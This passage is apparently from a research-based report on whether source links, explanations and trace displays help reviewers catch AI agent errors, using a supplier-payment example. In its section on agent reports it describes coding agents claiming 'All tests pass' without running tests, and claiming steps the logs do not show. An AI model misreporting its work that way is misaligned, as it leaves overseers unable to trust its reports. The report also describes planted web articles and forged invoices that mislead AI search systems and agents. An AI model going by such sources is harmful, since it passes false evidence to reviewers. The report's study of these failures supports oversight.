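Kim and colleagues had earlier watched 16 people use ChatGPT over video calls while thinking aloud. These participants checked sources much more often, in 64% of the cases where sources were available. The tasks differed, so we can't attribute the whole difference to being watched, but people probably check more when they know somebody is watching. A pilot in which the project team sits next to the reviewers would then overstate how much they check later.

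### Why the three experiments seem to disagree

| | Ding and colleagues | Li and Aral | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people did | Rated answers to their own questions | Rated answers about public issues | Answered factual questions |
| Compared right and wrong AI answers | No | No | Yes |
| Links | Valid or random | Valid, or one bad link | Real and relevant |
| Payment | $2.00 | $2.40 | $3.75 |

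The difference between ratings and decisions best explains why the findings differ, and the third experiment provides the strongest evidence for this. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, links raised people's confidence in their final answer from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7, and their rating of how well Theta had justified its answer from 2.81 to 3.90. The share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question fell from 65% to 47%. With only these measures, Kim and colleagues would have found, like the other two teams, that links raise trust. But links also led the same people to accept fewer wrong answers on the same questions.

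This is possible because the two effects can come from different people. Seeing links can reassure anyone, including the majority who never open one. The minority who open a source may find that it contradicts the answer and change their minds, and they may then feel confident too, because they have seen the evidence. The average rating goes up in both groups, while errors fall mostly in the second. In comments after the experiment, 45 participants wrote that they had departed from Theta's answer when it conflicted with the sources. Others wrote that having sources made an answer more credible.

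The effect of links also depends on whether they work. Ding and colleagues used random citations, which can't correct anyone's mistakes, so they could only have found that citations reassured people or disappointed the few who looked at them. Kim and colleagues warn that junk sources might make wrong answers look more trustworthy, but their experiment doesn't test this. If an agent's links are often broken, they will probably reassure users without helping them catch errors.

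It is harder to assess how much participants' motivation to be right affected the results. All three teams paid a fixed sum, so money doesn't explain the disagreement. The tasks may explain some of it, because someone who has to answer a factual question has more reason to open a source than someone who only has to rate how trustworthy an answer seems. None of the participants had to answer to an employer for a costly mistake, and higher stakes would probably make people check more. In a survey of 1,000 American AI users by Warren and colleagues, 39% gave an important or high-stakes subject as a reason for double-checking. But even people with a strong reason to check need a source that can show them when the answer is wrong.

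### Newer experiments

Three studies from 2026 test parts of this explanation, though none repeats the earlier experiments exactly.

Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 US adults a screenshot of one chatbot answer about plant care, physics or a blood-pressure drug. Some screenshots had source icons, some had a statement of the AI's confidence, and some had neither. Source icons did not raise trust significantly compared with having neither. This is compatible with Li and Aral's result, since the experiment would probably miss an effect as small as theirs when only about 500 people saw plain source icons and each rated a single answer. But it suggests that links reassure people only modestly. An interviewee in the same project described that reassurance, saying of a link that "it makes it seem like they actually went in and did research".

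People saw the answers in screenshots, so they couldn't open anything, and they barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. They rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 out of 5 and of wrong ones at 3.63, although the wrong ones included a starting dose of the drug that was five times too high. When the researchers told people whether the answer was right, trust depended heavily on that, and the icons no longer affected it.

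Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, tested citations that show the evidence for a claim when the reader hovers over it. Their chatbot analyses records of what visitors do on a website. Suppose it reports that 31.3% of users abandon their shopping carts. A reader who hovers over the number sees that the chatbot selected mobile visitors from South Africa, found that 67.3% put something in a cart and 36% went on to the checkout, and subtracted the second figure from the first. The reader can then see that 31.3% is a share of all these visitors, not just of those who put something in a cart.

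In an experiment in which all the chatbot's claims were right, people rated them as more accurate with these citations than with no explanation. In a second experiment, some claims were wrong, and people rated the wrong ones as less accurate with citations than with computer code or no explanation. Each experiment had only 90 participants split between the three versions, so the size of the effects is uncertain. But the results show that citations don't always raise ratings of right and wrong claims alike. Readers could reach the evidence with one hover, and it included the steps behind the number, so they could see where a calculation had gone wrong.

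In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 questions about skin conditions, first alone and then after seeing an AI's answer with passages from its sources. Before giving a final answer, they had to judge whether each passage supported the AI's answer, so nobody could skip the sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

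Worryingly, physicians often abandoned a correct answer when they thought a cited passage supported the AI's wrong one. In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) when they judged that none of the passages supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 (35%) when they judged that at least one did. The samples are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not vary the citations at random. A physician who already found the AI's answer persuasive may have been more inclined both to see support in a passage and to switch. The study also had no group that saw the AI's answers without citations, so we don't know how much of the overall improvement came from the sources.

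Still, these physicians had read the evidence, and it often seemed to support the wrong answer. The reviewer with the $48,200 invoice is in the same position. Kim and colleagues' participants could find sources that contradicted Theta's mistakes, but opening the invoice would probably only reassure the reviewer.

A vendor may report that customers trust its agent more since it added source links. These studies all make that claim plausible, but they don't make it a reason to buy the agent. The buyer should ask what share of wrong proposals and what share of right ones people accepted, with and without the links.

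## Test whether an opened source would expose the error

Opening a source helps a reviewer only if the page can show that the agent is wrong, and the supplier's invoice can't show this. To find out how often its agent's links would expose a mistake, a team can check the links in a sample of answers without involving reviewers. It makes sense to do this before trying to get reviewers to open more sources.

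### How to audit the links

1. Split the answer into claims that can each be right or wrong separately. "The invoice bills $48,200 for 500 units, due on 30 June" contains three. If the agent proposes an action, add the claims that the action depends on, even if the agent never wrote them down. A proposal to pay $48,200 implies that the company owes $48,200.
2. Match each claim to its link.
3. Open the page and mark the claim as supported, contradicted, silent (the page doesn't settle it either way) or unreachable (the link is dead, needs a login the reviewer lacks, or leads to a page too general to contain the evidence).
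4. If software did the marking, have a person repeat it for a sample of the passes and the failures.

Matching claims to links can be hard because a link at the end of a paragraph may belong to the last sentence or to all of them. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) applied such a link to every preceding sentence that had none of its own, while *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied it only to the nearest claim. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that many claims were supported by a different link in the same answer, and others by search results that the agent never cited. An auditor should mark each claim by its own link, since a reviewer would open that page, but should also note any support found elsewhere, because a misplaced link is a smaller problem than a false claim.

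The fourth step matters because audit software makes mistakes too. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers were to sources that don't exist. After a reader questioned the figure, a re-check found that errors in the audit had produced it. In *Auditable by Construction* (2026), which tests AI systems on financial questions, human reviewers found two to three times as many correct answers as the automatic scorer, because the scorer gave no credit for correct answers that were worded differently.

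### Citation precision and recall

Two ratios summarise the marks. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) traces them to ALCE, a 2023 benchmark by Gao and colleagues. Details vary between audits, but the basic versions are:

Citation precision = links that support their claim ÷ all links

Citation recall = claims that their links fully support ÷ all claims that need evidence

A link counts once for each claim it accompanies. Suppose an agent's note on a supplier makes ten claims. Two have no link, six have one link each and two have two links each, for a total of ten links. The auditor finds that six links support their claims, two don't address their claims, one contradicts its claim and one can't be opened. Precision is 6 ÷ 10 = 60%. Two of the supporting links belong to the same claim, so only five of the ten claims are supported and recall is 5 ÷ 10 = 50%.

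If the agent dropped its four failed links, precision would rise to 100% and recall would stay at 50%. A vendor who quotes only precision may therefore have an agent that leaves its weakest claims without links. It also helps to know how many claims the sources contradicted. Both ratios count a claim the source contradicts the same as one it doesn't address, but only a contradiction shows the reviewer that something is wrong.

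In the case of the $48,200 payment, both ratios depend heavily on which claims the auditor lists. If the auditor lists only the claim that the supplier billed $48,200, the invoice supports it and both ratios are 100%. If the auditor adds the implied claim that the company owes $48,200, both fall to 50%, because the invoice doesn't mention the contract's discount.

### How often cited pages support the claims

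Early audits found many references to sources that didn't exist. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced SourceCheckup, a tool that splits medical answers into statements and compares each with its sources. According to Stanford HAI, the team tested five leading models on 1,200 questions, yielding more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources, and four of the five often made up references. In Zhang and colleagues' summary of the result, half or more of the models' responses lacked full support.

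Agents that search the web now mostly link to real pages, and their most common citation error is linking to a page that doesn't support the claim. Onweller and colleagues at PricewaterhouseCoopers gave 14 models 130 research queries and checked whether each link worked, whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the facts in the claim. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a relevant page, but only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) supported the facts. A reviewer who only confirms that a link opens a page on the right topic therefore learns very little about whether the page supports the claim.

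The remaining 23% to 61% are not all false claims, because the audit gave a zero to any claim that the page contradicted or did not mention, or that the judge, a language model, was unsure about. Applying one link to several sentences probably lowered the scores too, since a writer may have meant it for only the last one.

Cited sources supported the models' claims less well when the models searched more. When the researchers raised the limit on tool calls (searches and other steps) from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's support score fell from 79% to 17%, and Claude Opus 4.6's from 80% to 58%. The links still worked and the pages were still relevant. The test covered only two models, both since superseded, but a team that lets its agent search longer should repeat the audit rather than assume the citations have improved.

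The lower citation figures from 2026 came from different queries and marking rules than the 2025 figures, so they don't show that citations got worse. *DeepResearch Bench* (2025) measured citation accuracy of 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026). The 2026 paper also describes DRACO, a newer test of 100 tasks drawn from real use of Perplexity in ten fields. The best system scored 65% on citation quality, and the marking scheme penalised errors most heavily in medicine and law.

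AI models also still invent references. In *Preliminary evaluation of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.3 in selected PET/CT clinical scenarios*, GPT-5.3 gave invalid references in 2 of 27 medical imaging tasks and fully valid ones in only 9. In most of the others, at least one reference had an outdated web address or was too generic to check.

A word-for-word quote saves the reader from searching a long page, but it may leave out part of the evidence. Zhang and colleagues gave 14 models sections of heart and diabetes guidelines, asked 222 clinical questions and required a quote for every claim. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quote to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotes fully supported only 37.1% of them, compared with 75.6% for GPT-5.4. Most of the shortfall came from quotes that gave partial support, for example by backing one detail of a claim and omitting another. When the researchers searched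 the same guideline sections for better quotes, the share of Claude's claims with full support rose to 85.1%. A clinician who opened the section could therefore have checked far more than one who read only the quote.

### Financial reports and filings

At JPMorganChase, Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2026), in *Deep FinResearch Bench*, had four AI research agents write investment reports on 25 large US companies. They split each report into claims and used language models to compare these with the cited sources. The table gives the results for reports that followed the format of one professional research firm:

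| Agent | Source supports the claim | Claim not in the source | Link too generic, changeable or inaccessible |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 86.0% | 11.2% | 2.9% |
| Perplexity | 75.6% | 18.5% | 5.9% |
| Gemini | 69.6% | 17.3% | 13.1% |
| Grok | 53.2% | 34.1% | 12.7% |

An average OpenAI report had 23 claims, about three of which lacked support that a reader could confirm. An average Grok report had 19, about nine of which lacked such support. For every agent, sources supported numerical claims less often than descriptive ones, which is a problem in a field that relies on numbers. These agents date from 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about today's products. The separate column for unusable links is still worth copying, because a link to a company's investor relations homepage opens correctly but gives a reviewer almost no help.

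*Show Your Work* (Nandula, 2026) tested whether software could do the checking. Ten small open models answered 1,000 questions about 90 filings by US companies, with a page and a verbatim quote containing the figure for each answer. Software confirmed that the quote was on the page and the figure was in the quote. Across the ten models, 944 answers were wrong but passed every check. In 57% of these, the digits were right but the scale or unit was wrong, such as thousands instead of millions. In 30%, the figure came from the right line but the wrong period or column.

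In one case, the question was about Bank of America's net change in derivatives over nine months. The line in the filing contains four numbers, and the model picked −$2,874 million instead of the correct $3,145 million. A person who opens the filing can see the column headings, which the software ignored. But a hurried reviewer who searches the page for "2,874" will find it and feel reassured.

Nandula also let the models try again after a failed check. Retrying raised accuracy by up to 3.9 percentage points but never reduced the number of wrong answers that passed, and for four models it clearly increased that number. A model can pass the check by finding a line that happens to contain its wrong number. A team that makes its agent retry until the citation passes may end up with the same errors supported by more convincing citations.

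An answer can also be right when its citation is wrong. In *Same-Number Citation Swaps*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) examined 192 calculations by GPT-4.1-mini, an older small model, and found 27 that reached the right answer while citing cells that didn't support it. An AI assistant judged whether the cells supported the answers, and people have not fully confirmed its labels. This mistake is easy to make in financial tables because they repeat numbers. In one of the tables, a stock index stands at $191 in both the 2010 and 2011 columns, so a citation to the wrong year still shows the expected figure, which it wouldn't if the two years differed.

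### Which errors a link can reveal

An audit gives an overall rate, but a reviewer needs to know which kinds of mistake the linked page would reveal. The middle column of this table assumes the reviewer opens the page and reads it properly.

| Error | Would the linked page show it? | In the supplier payment |
|---|---|---|
| Misquoted figure | Yes | The agent writes $42,800, but the invoice shows $48,200 |
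| Wrong unit, period or column | Yes, if the reviewer reads the headings | The agent takes last month's total from a supplier statement |
| Wrong calculation from right figures | Only if the reviewer redoes it | The agent links the invoice and contract but deducts $241, not $2,410 |
| Conclusion stronger than the evidence | Only if the reviewer reads the qualifications | The agent calls a discount automatic when it requires payment within ten days |
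| Outdated document | Only if it has a date, and the reviewer knows to expect a newer one | The agent links last year's contract, with a 3% discount |
| Relevant document left out | No | The agent links the invoice and not the contract |
| Poor or planted source | No, because the page matches the error | The agent links a forged invoice |

A reviewer can miss an overstated conclusion even after finding support for it, because the qualification may be in another document. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* describes a report which said that a technique "fundamentally resolves" a problem, although according to the report's own sources the technique only reduces it. A language-model judge compared the main conclusions of reports with everything they cited. On one set of research questions, it found material overstatement in 27% of conclusions by GPT Sol 5.6, 52% by Claude Opus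 5.5 and 93% by Gemini Deep Research. A human annotator agreed with only 62% of the judge's warnings in a sample, so the exact percentages are doubtful, but the differences between systems are large.

Outdated documents are a particular risk in finance, where an old contract looks just like the current one. If the agent applies last year's 3% discount, it proposes $46,754 and the company overpays by $964, even though both linked documents are genuine and the arithmetic is correct. Ouyang and Narechania rated how current the references of nine AI systems were in July 2025, and the average ratings varied widely, from 1.76 to 3.39 out of 4.

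The actual $48,200 mistake is an omission. To audit for omissions, somebody who knows the work should first list the documents that could change the decision, then look at the agent's links and count how many of those documents it linked. For a supplier payment, the list might include the contract, the purchase order, the delivery note and any credit notes. An agent can have perfect citation precision and still link only one of five listed documents, which leaves reviewers little to check.

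Planted sources are worse than omissions because they supply false evidence. For *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) posted articles about a concept they had invented, and eight of ten AI search platforms cited them within seven days. A reader who opened those links would have found pages that agreed with the answer. After a platform first cited the planted articles, they appeared on average in 63% of its later answers about the invented concept, but in only 19% of those about an existing debate that people had already written about. The danger is therefore greatest when little else has been written about a subject, such as a new supplier.

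Outsiders can still mislead an agent that reads only a company's internal files, because they write the invoices. If a fraudster sends a forged invoice with a new account number, the agent may copy the number correctly, and a reviewer who opens the link will see that the two match. To catch the forgery, the reviewer has to compare the number with something the sender did not supply, such as the bank details already on file.

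### What the agent read and what it did

A link can at best show what an agent read, not what it did. When the job is finished, the reviewer usually gets a report that the agent wrote about its own work.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared such reports with the software's own log of actions in thousands of real coding sessions. The average report mentioned about 9% of the agent's actions. Some omission is expected, since the typical session had 59 actions and readers don't want a report as long as the log. The typical report made four claims about those actions. Claims that the log doesn't support are a more serious problem. One agent reported "All tests pass" after searching the test files without running any tests. Another reported that it had sent its changes to the shared copy of the code, but the log contained no such step.

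It isn't clear how common these false reports are. The researchers used a language model to check whether the log supported each claim, and it marked 35.3% as unsupported. They then marked 99 claims by hand, and their marks matched the model's on only 56%. When the two differed, the model had usually accepted a claim that the researchers rejected. It accepted 67% of the sample, while they accepted 36%. The researchers draw no conclusion from the 35.3% figure, and the hand-marked sample was not representative enough to provide a better estimate.

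Reports were also less faithful when the agent had departed from its stated plan. The sequence of steps in the report then tended to resemble the plan more than the log, so a reviewer who had approved the plan might take the report as confirmation that the agent carried it out. All of these sessions involved coding, and finance agents may report differently, but reports can be compared with logs in the same way wherever software records the agent's actions independently.

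Suppose the accounts agent finds the contract, proposes the correct $45,790 and gets approval. It then reports that it has paid the supplier, and links to the invoice and the contract. These documents support the amount, but they can't show whether the agent sent the money once, twice or not at all, or which account received it. To check that, the reviewer needs the bank statement, which the agent doesn't write.

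## Design source links and explanations that make checking easier

Reviewers may skip a source that would expose the agent's error, because checking takes time and most checks find nothing. Designers can make a check quicker or more likely to reveal a mistake, but they can also make the agent look more reliable, which gives people less reason to check.

### When a check is worth its cost

On average, a check pays for itself when

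p × L × d > c

Here p is the chance that the agent's proposal is wrong, L is the loss if nobody catches the error, d is the chance that the check would reveal it, and c is the cost of the check, including the reviewer's time.

Suppose 2% of an agent's proposals are wrong, an error costs $500, and checking catches half of the errors. Each check then saves 2% × $500 × 0.5 = $5 on average. If a check takes $3 of the reviewer's time, it is worth doing. If only 0.5% of proposals are wrong, the same check saves $1.25 and still costs $3, so a sensible reviewer skips it. The check breaks even at an error rate of 1.2%.

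So a team shouldn't aim to have reviewers open every link. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), a proposal for how to study checking, points out that more user activity is not better in itself, because it takes time and effort.

A source link can make checking cheaper and still lead to less of it, because reviewers don't know the true error rate and act on their own estimate, which the link can lower. Suppose a new link cuts the cost of the check from $3 to $2, but also makes the agent look so reliable that the reviewer now puts the chance of an error at 0.7%. The check then seems to be worth only $1.75, so the reviewer skips it, although it is still worth $5. Li and Aral found that links raised trust only slightly on average, so an effect this large is probably rare, but reviewers whose estimate is already near the break-even point would stop checking after only a small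 increase in trust.

Reviewers may also weigh the loss differently than their employer does, because the company loses the $500, while the reviewer spends the time checking and may never hear about the mistake.

The formula leaves some things out, such as good payments that a check wrongly stops, but it shows the problem with the link in the $48,200 supplier payment. A reviewer can't find the missing discount by reading the invoice, so for that error d is zero and the check is worth nothing, however quickly the invoice opens.

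### Explanations that don't help people check

Many AI systems explain their recommendations, and designers have long hoped that people would notice bad explanations and reject the advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested this with 1,626 participants in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. An AI, about as accurate as they were, recommended an answer and gave its confidence. Some participants also saw an explanation, such as highlights on the words that most influenced the AI.

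On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. Together they were right 89% of the time without an explanation and 88% with the highlighting. Explanations didn't significantly improve overall accuracy on any of the tasks. They made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong, so the gains when the AI was right roughly cancelled the losses when it was wrong.

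The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a book review, people did 5% better with highlighting than without it. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of these mistakes were obvious to people, who may then have learned to rely on the AI less.

Neither of two attempts to improve the explanations raised accuracy significantly. Some participants saw highlights chosen by a person, and some saw the strongest evidence for the opposite answer as well, at least when the AI was unsure. For beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the human-chosen highlights called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. A vendor could mislead buyers by citing those ratings as proof that its explanations work.

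The formula may explain why highlighting did so little. The highlighting showed what had influenced the AI, but it didn't make the answer much easier to check. People still had to read a beer review to know whether it was positive, and judging one took them only about 17 seconds anyway.

### Making people think before they accept

If people don't engage with explanations, designers can try to make them do so, an approach researchers call cognitive forcing. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three versions with 199 people, who looked at photos of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. One version hid the AI's suggestion until people asked for it. Another made them answer before they saw it, then let them change their answer. The third made them wait 30 seconds for it.

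The AI's suggestions were right 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. People could have noticed this by comparing the photo with the AI's list of ingredients, so the task resembles the supplier payment, where the agent has left out the contract. These are the results for choosing which ingredient to remove:

| | No AI | AI with an ordinary explanation | AI with cognitive forcing |
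|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right choice over all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of right choices when the AI was wrong, but people still did much worse on those questions than people with no AI. It made no real difference to overall accuracy. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, people chose correctly about 72% of the time with ordinary explanations and 67% with forcing, a drop that roughly offset the gain. As with links, whether forcing is worthwhile depends on how much more a bad payment costs than a delayed good one.

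The three kinds of forcing did not differ significantly in their effects. The experiment therefore gives no reason to prefer making people answer first over making them wait 30 seconds, although answering first sounds like the strictest kind. If the first answers of the people who answered before seeing the AI's were about as good as those of the group without an AI, many of these people probably abandoned a right answer once they saw the AI's wrong one, as many of the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study did.

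People found the forcing designs more complex. Across all the designs, people who trusted and liked the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, which is another reason not to choose a design by its satisfaction scores. When Buçinca and colleagues counted only answers that named both the right ingredient and the best replacement, forcing mainly helped people who enjoy demanding mental work. On the simpler choice in the table, it helped everyone by similar amounts.

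A gentler approach is to give people only part of the explanation. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, de Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) asked 264 people to find the shortest path through a network and 210 others to correct spelling and grammar. Everyone saw a suggested solution, with either no explanation, a partial explanation or a full one. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions, though the results varied with the difficulty of the task and how much people like to think. On a payment screen, an agent could show the invoice total and the discount rate and leave the reviewer to work out the amount due. Nobody seems to have tested this on payments, but it would add only a few seconds.

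Forcing designs make people look harder without giving them new information. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) argues that these designs still explain only the machine's own decision and offer nothing helpful about the alternatives. For example, making a reviewer look at the supplier's invoice for 30 seconds before approving won't reveal the discount, because it isn't on the invoice. Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried a different approach in an investment task, with an AI that builds on the person's own reasoning instead of recommending an answer. It fitted into people's decision-making better than an AI that made recommendations, but that doesn't show whether they caught more errors.

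It is also unclear whether forcing keeps working, because researchers have mostly tested it in single sessions (de Jong, 2026, *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*). In experiments for a doctoral thesis in Munich, Zelun Tony Zhang found that people are especially prone to overrely on AI when decisions are difficult and after repeated use. A payment reviewer who faces the same 30-second wait 20 times a day will probably start reading email during it instead of checking the payment.

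### Making the check easier than the task

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, offer a different account of why explanations fail. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, much as in the formula above. In most earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task, so people had little reason to check it. If that is right, explanations should help when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

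Across five studies, 731 people had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path from the start to that exit, and when the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. Anyone who followed the path could find the mistake without solving the maze.

In small mazes of 10 by 10 squares, the highlighted path did not change how often people accepted wrong answers, and in medium ones it had no clear effect. In mazes of 50 by 50 squares, which are slow to solve by hand, people accepted wrong answers less often when the path was highlighted. When the explanation gave the same path in words ("left, up, right, up"), people did no better than with no explanation, presumably because they had to trace each step themselves to check it.

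Another version turned the path blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. With so few people, the true rate could well be above zero. But software has to detect that the path has crossed a wall before it can change the colour, so it could reject the answer before a person sees it. Similarly, if a company's software can detect that a payment ignores a discount in the contract, it should stop the payment rather than highlight the problem for a reviewer. Reviewers are more useful for errors that software can't detect but can make easier to see.

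A path that simply stopped at the wall was not clearly better than a complete one. Only 16 people saw the shortened path, and it was incomplete only when the AI was wrong, so this result doesn't contradict the finding on partial explanations.

In a study with 114 people, participants accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned 50 cents for each correct maze than when they earned one cent. This supports the idea that reviewers check less when less is at stake. A company can tell reviewers the consequences of the errors they miss, which is easier than redesigning the screen.

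Buçinca and colleagues disagree with Vasconcelos and colleagues about why people overrely on AI. Buçinca and colleagues think people rarely evaluate each explanation and instead form a general impression of whether the AI is competent, so designers have to interrupt them. Vasconcelos and colleagues think people will check if the benefit justifies the effort. Both could be partly right, since people may form habits that save effort without weighing the benefit each time. It makes sense for designers to make checking easier first, because that also saves time for reviewers who were already careful, while interruptions slow everyone down.

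### Whether a check is possible at all

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) goes further, arguing that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. It compares the maze to computer science problems whose solutions are slow to find but quick to check. An explanation of how the AI reached its answer is less useful than one that helps people check it, because even a completely accurate account can describe faulty reasoning.

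One paper listed 29 comparisons from earlier studies of whether people working with an AI and its explanations did better than either the people or the AI alone. They did better in all five comparisons where the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. Of the 24 where it didn't, 21 showed no such benefit. In the other three, people also did better than either alone when they saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence, so the explanations may have added nothing.

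This pattern may be less clear than it looks, because Fok and Weld judged which explanations allowed verification after the results were public. They note that this is a matter of degree, so knowing that a study had succeeded could have influenced a close call. But the maze experiments used random assignment and support the same idea, so the pattern is a reasonable guide.

The failures include studies of stock prices, lending and fraud detection, which should worry anyone buying such a tool for a finance department. The explanations in these studies typically showed which factors had influenced the prediction. If an agent recommends refusing a loan because of the applicant's income, a reviewer can check the income, but no source link can show whether the applicant will repay. For predictions like this, a company should judge the agent by how its past predictions turned out, rather than expect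 a reviewer to spot each bad one.

Amounts owed under a contract are much easier to verify. Fok and Weld say that a passage extracted from a trusted source is one of the few kinds of explanation that let people verify a factual answer. This doesn't work if the source is untrustworthy, such as a forged invoice.

### Reviewing an agent's steps

An agent may take dozens of steps before it answers, and many products show reviewers a trace, which is a record of those steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find errors from a trace. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system whose agent browses the web. Each had only 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company, so the numbers are rough.

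In the first study, people used the ordinary trace, which combines text, summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common error was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. People noticed this in only three of the six attempts where it happened. One participant noticed that the agent had used an unofficial website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." Participants found the trace long and repetitive.

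The second study compared three shorter displays of finished work, each with screenshots behind it. The flowchart showed the agent's actions in order. The linked citations were a short written account in which people could click on underlined phrases to see the evidence. The list of requirements and assumptions showed what had to be true for the answer to be right, whether the agent had met each condition, and what it had taken for granted, for example that a family visiting a museum would bring no guests. The percentages in the paper correspond to these counts:

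| Display | Errors found in wrong answers | Right answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Linked citations | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

Only six answers separate the best display from the worst. Each display also came with different tasks, so the list may have had easier ones. People took the longest with the list and went back to the full trace more often, so some of its advantage may come from extra reading.

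When people accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. An agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a price, and a flowchart shows the plan more clearly than the misreading. For the supplier payment, a flowchart might read "open invoice, find total, propose payment", which looks fine even if the agent misread the total.

The interface in the third study put the requirements, assumptions and citations next to the full trace and linked them together. Twelve new participants each reviewed four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace, and half of the answers in each set were wrong. Accuracy was 77% with the new interface and 73% with the ordinary trace, a difference of two answers out of 48. The paper's figures imply that people caught the same number of errors with both, 13 out of 24, and that the difference came from accepting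 two more of the right answers with the new interface.

People found errors faster with the new interface, in an average of 230 seconds instead of 271, though this could be due to chance. They were also more confident when they accepted wrong answers. With the old trace, their confidence averaged 3.64 out of 7 for wrong answers they accepted, clearly lower than the 5.05 for right ones. With the new interface, the averages were 4.82 for wrong answers and 4.71 for right ones. A manager who rechecked low-confidence approvals would have caught some errors with the old trace, but low confidence would not have helped identify errors with the new interface.

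Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green check marks beside completed requirements may have contributed to the problem. These marks were based on the agent's own account, so a requirement got one even if the trace wrongly listed it as met. A product should reserve check marks for facts that separate software has confirmed, and use a neutral label such as "agent reports" for the rest.

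The researchers made these displays by hand. A real product would have to generate the requirements and assumptions automatically, and would probably miss some. In the third study, participants could browse the web and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the interfaces.

### Where to put the sources

In the experiment by He and Liu described earlier, a sidebar got the most hovers over sources, while a list that stays closed until clicked got the most reading. *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (He and Liu, 2025) reports a similar experiment they ran before that one, in which they asked 394 people to write a short essay using one of the same four layouts or an assistant that showed no sources. The closed list again got the most clicks, an average of 0.85 per person, and the card that pops up over a citation got the fewest, 0.32. The list at the foot of the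 answer and the sidebar got about 25 hovers each, but most people never clicked through to a source.

With these two layouts, people opened sources about four or five times as often in the later experiment as in the earlier one. The AI model and essay questions were the same, but people in the later experiment had to watch a tutorial about the sources and cite at least four of them. The comparison is not randomised, but the change is bigger than the difference between the best and worst layouts in either experiment. A finance team may therefore get more from requiring reviewers to record which contract clause sets the price than from moving the links.

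The pop-up card showed the source's title, website and a short extract, which may have been all that some people needed, so fewer clicks on it are not necessarily bad. A preview of the invoice, for example, would be enough to catch a misread total. But an extract could leave out a condition further down the page, and a reader satisfied with the extract wouldn't open the page to find it.

The best layout also depends on how many sources there are. In the later experiment, where a language model graded the essays, He and Liu found that the sidebar helped people combine sources only when the assistant gave many citations. Their figures imply that the sidebar did better than the closed list above about 22 citations over the whole conversation. With fewer, it seemed to hinder people. None of the layouts significantly changed how much people trusted the assistant.

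The sidebar may persuade people as well as inform them. In the 2025 experiment, people who used it moved further towards agreeing with the position under discussion than people who saw no sources. This was one of many comparisons, so the difference may be due to chance, but it is a reason to measure whether displaying sources prominently makes reviewers approve more wrong payments.

Both experiments tracked cursor movements, not eye movements. Someone can read a visible source card without touching it, or rest the cursor on a card while reading something else. An eye-tracking study could distinguish these cases, but people can look at evidence without taking it in, as some students in Manzey's study did.

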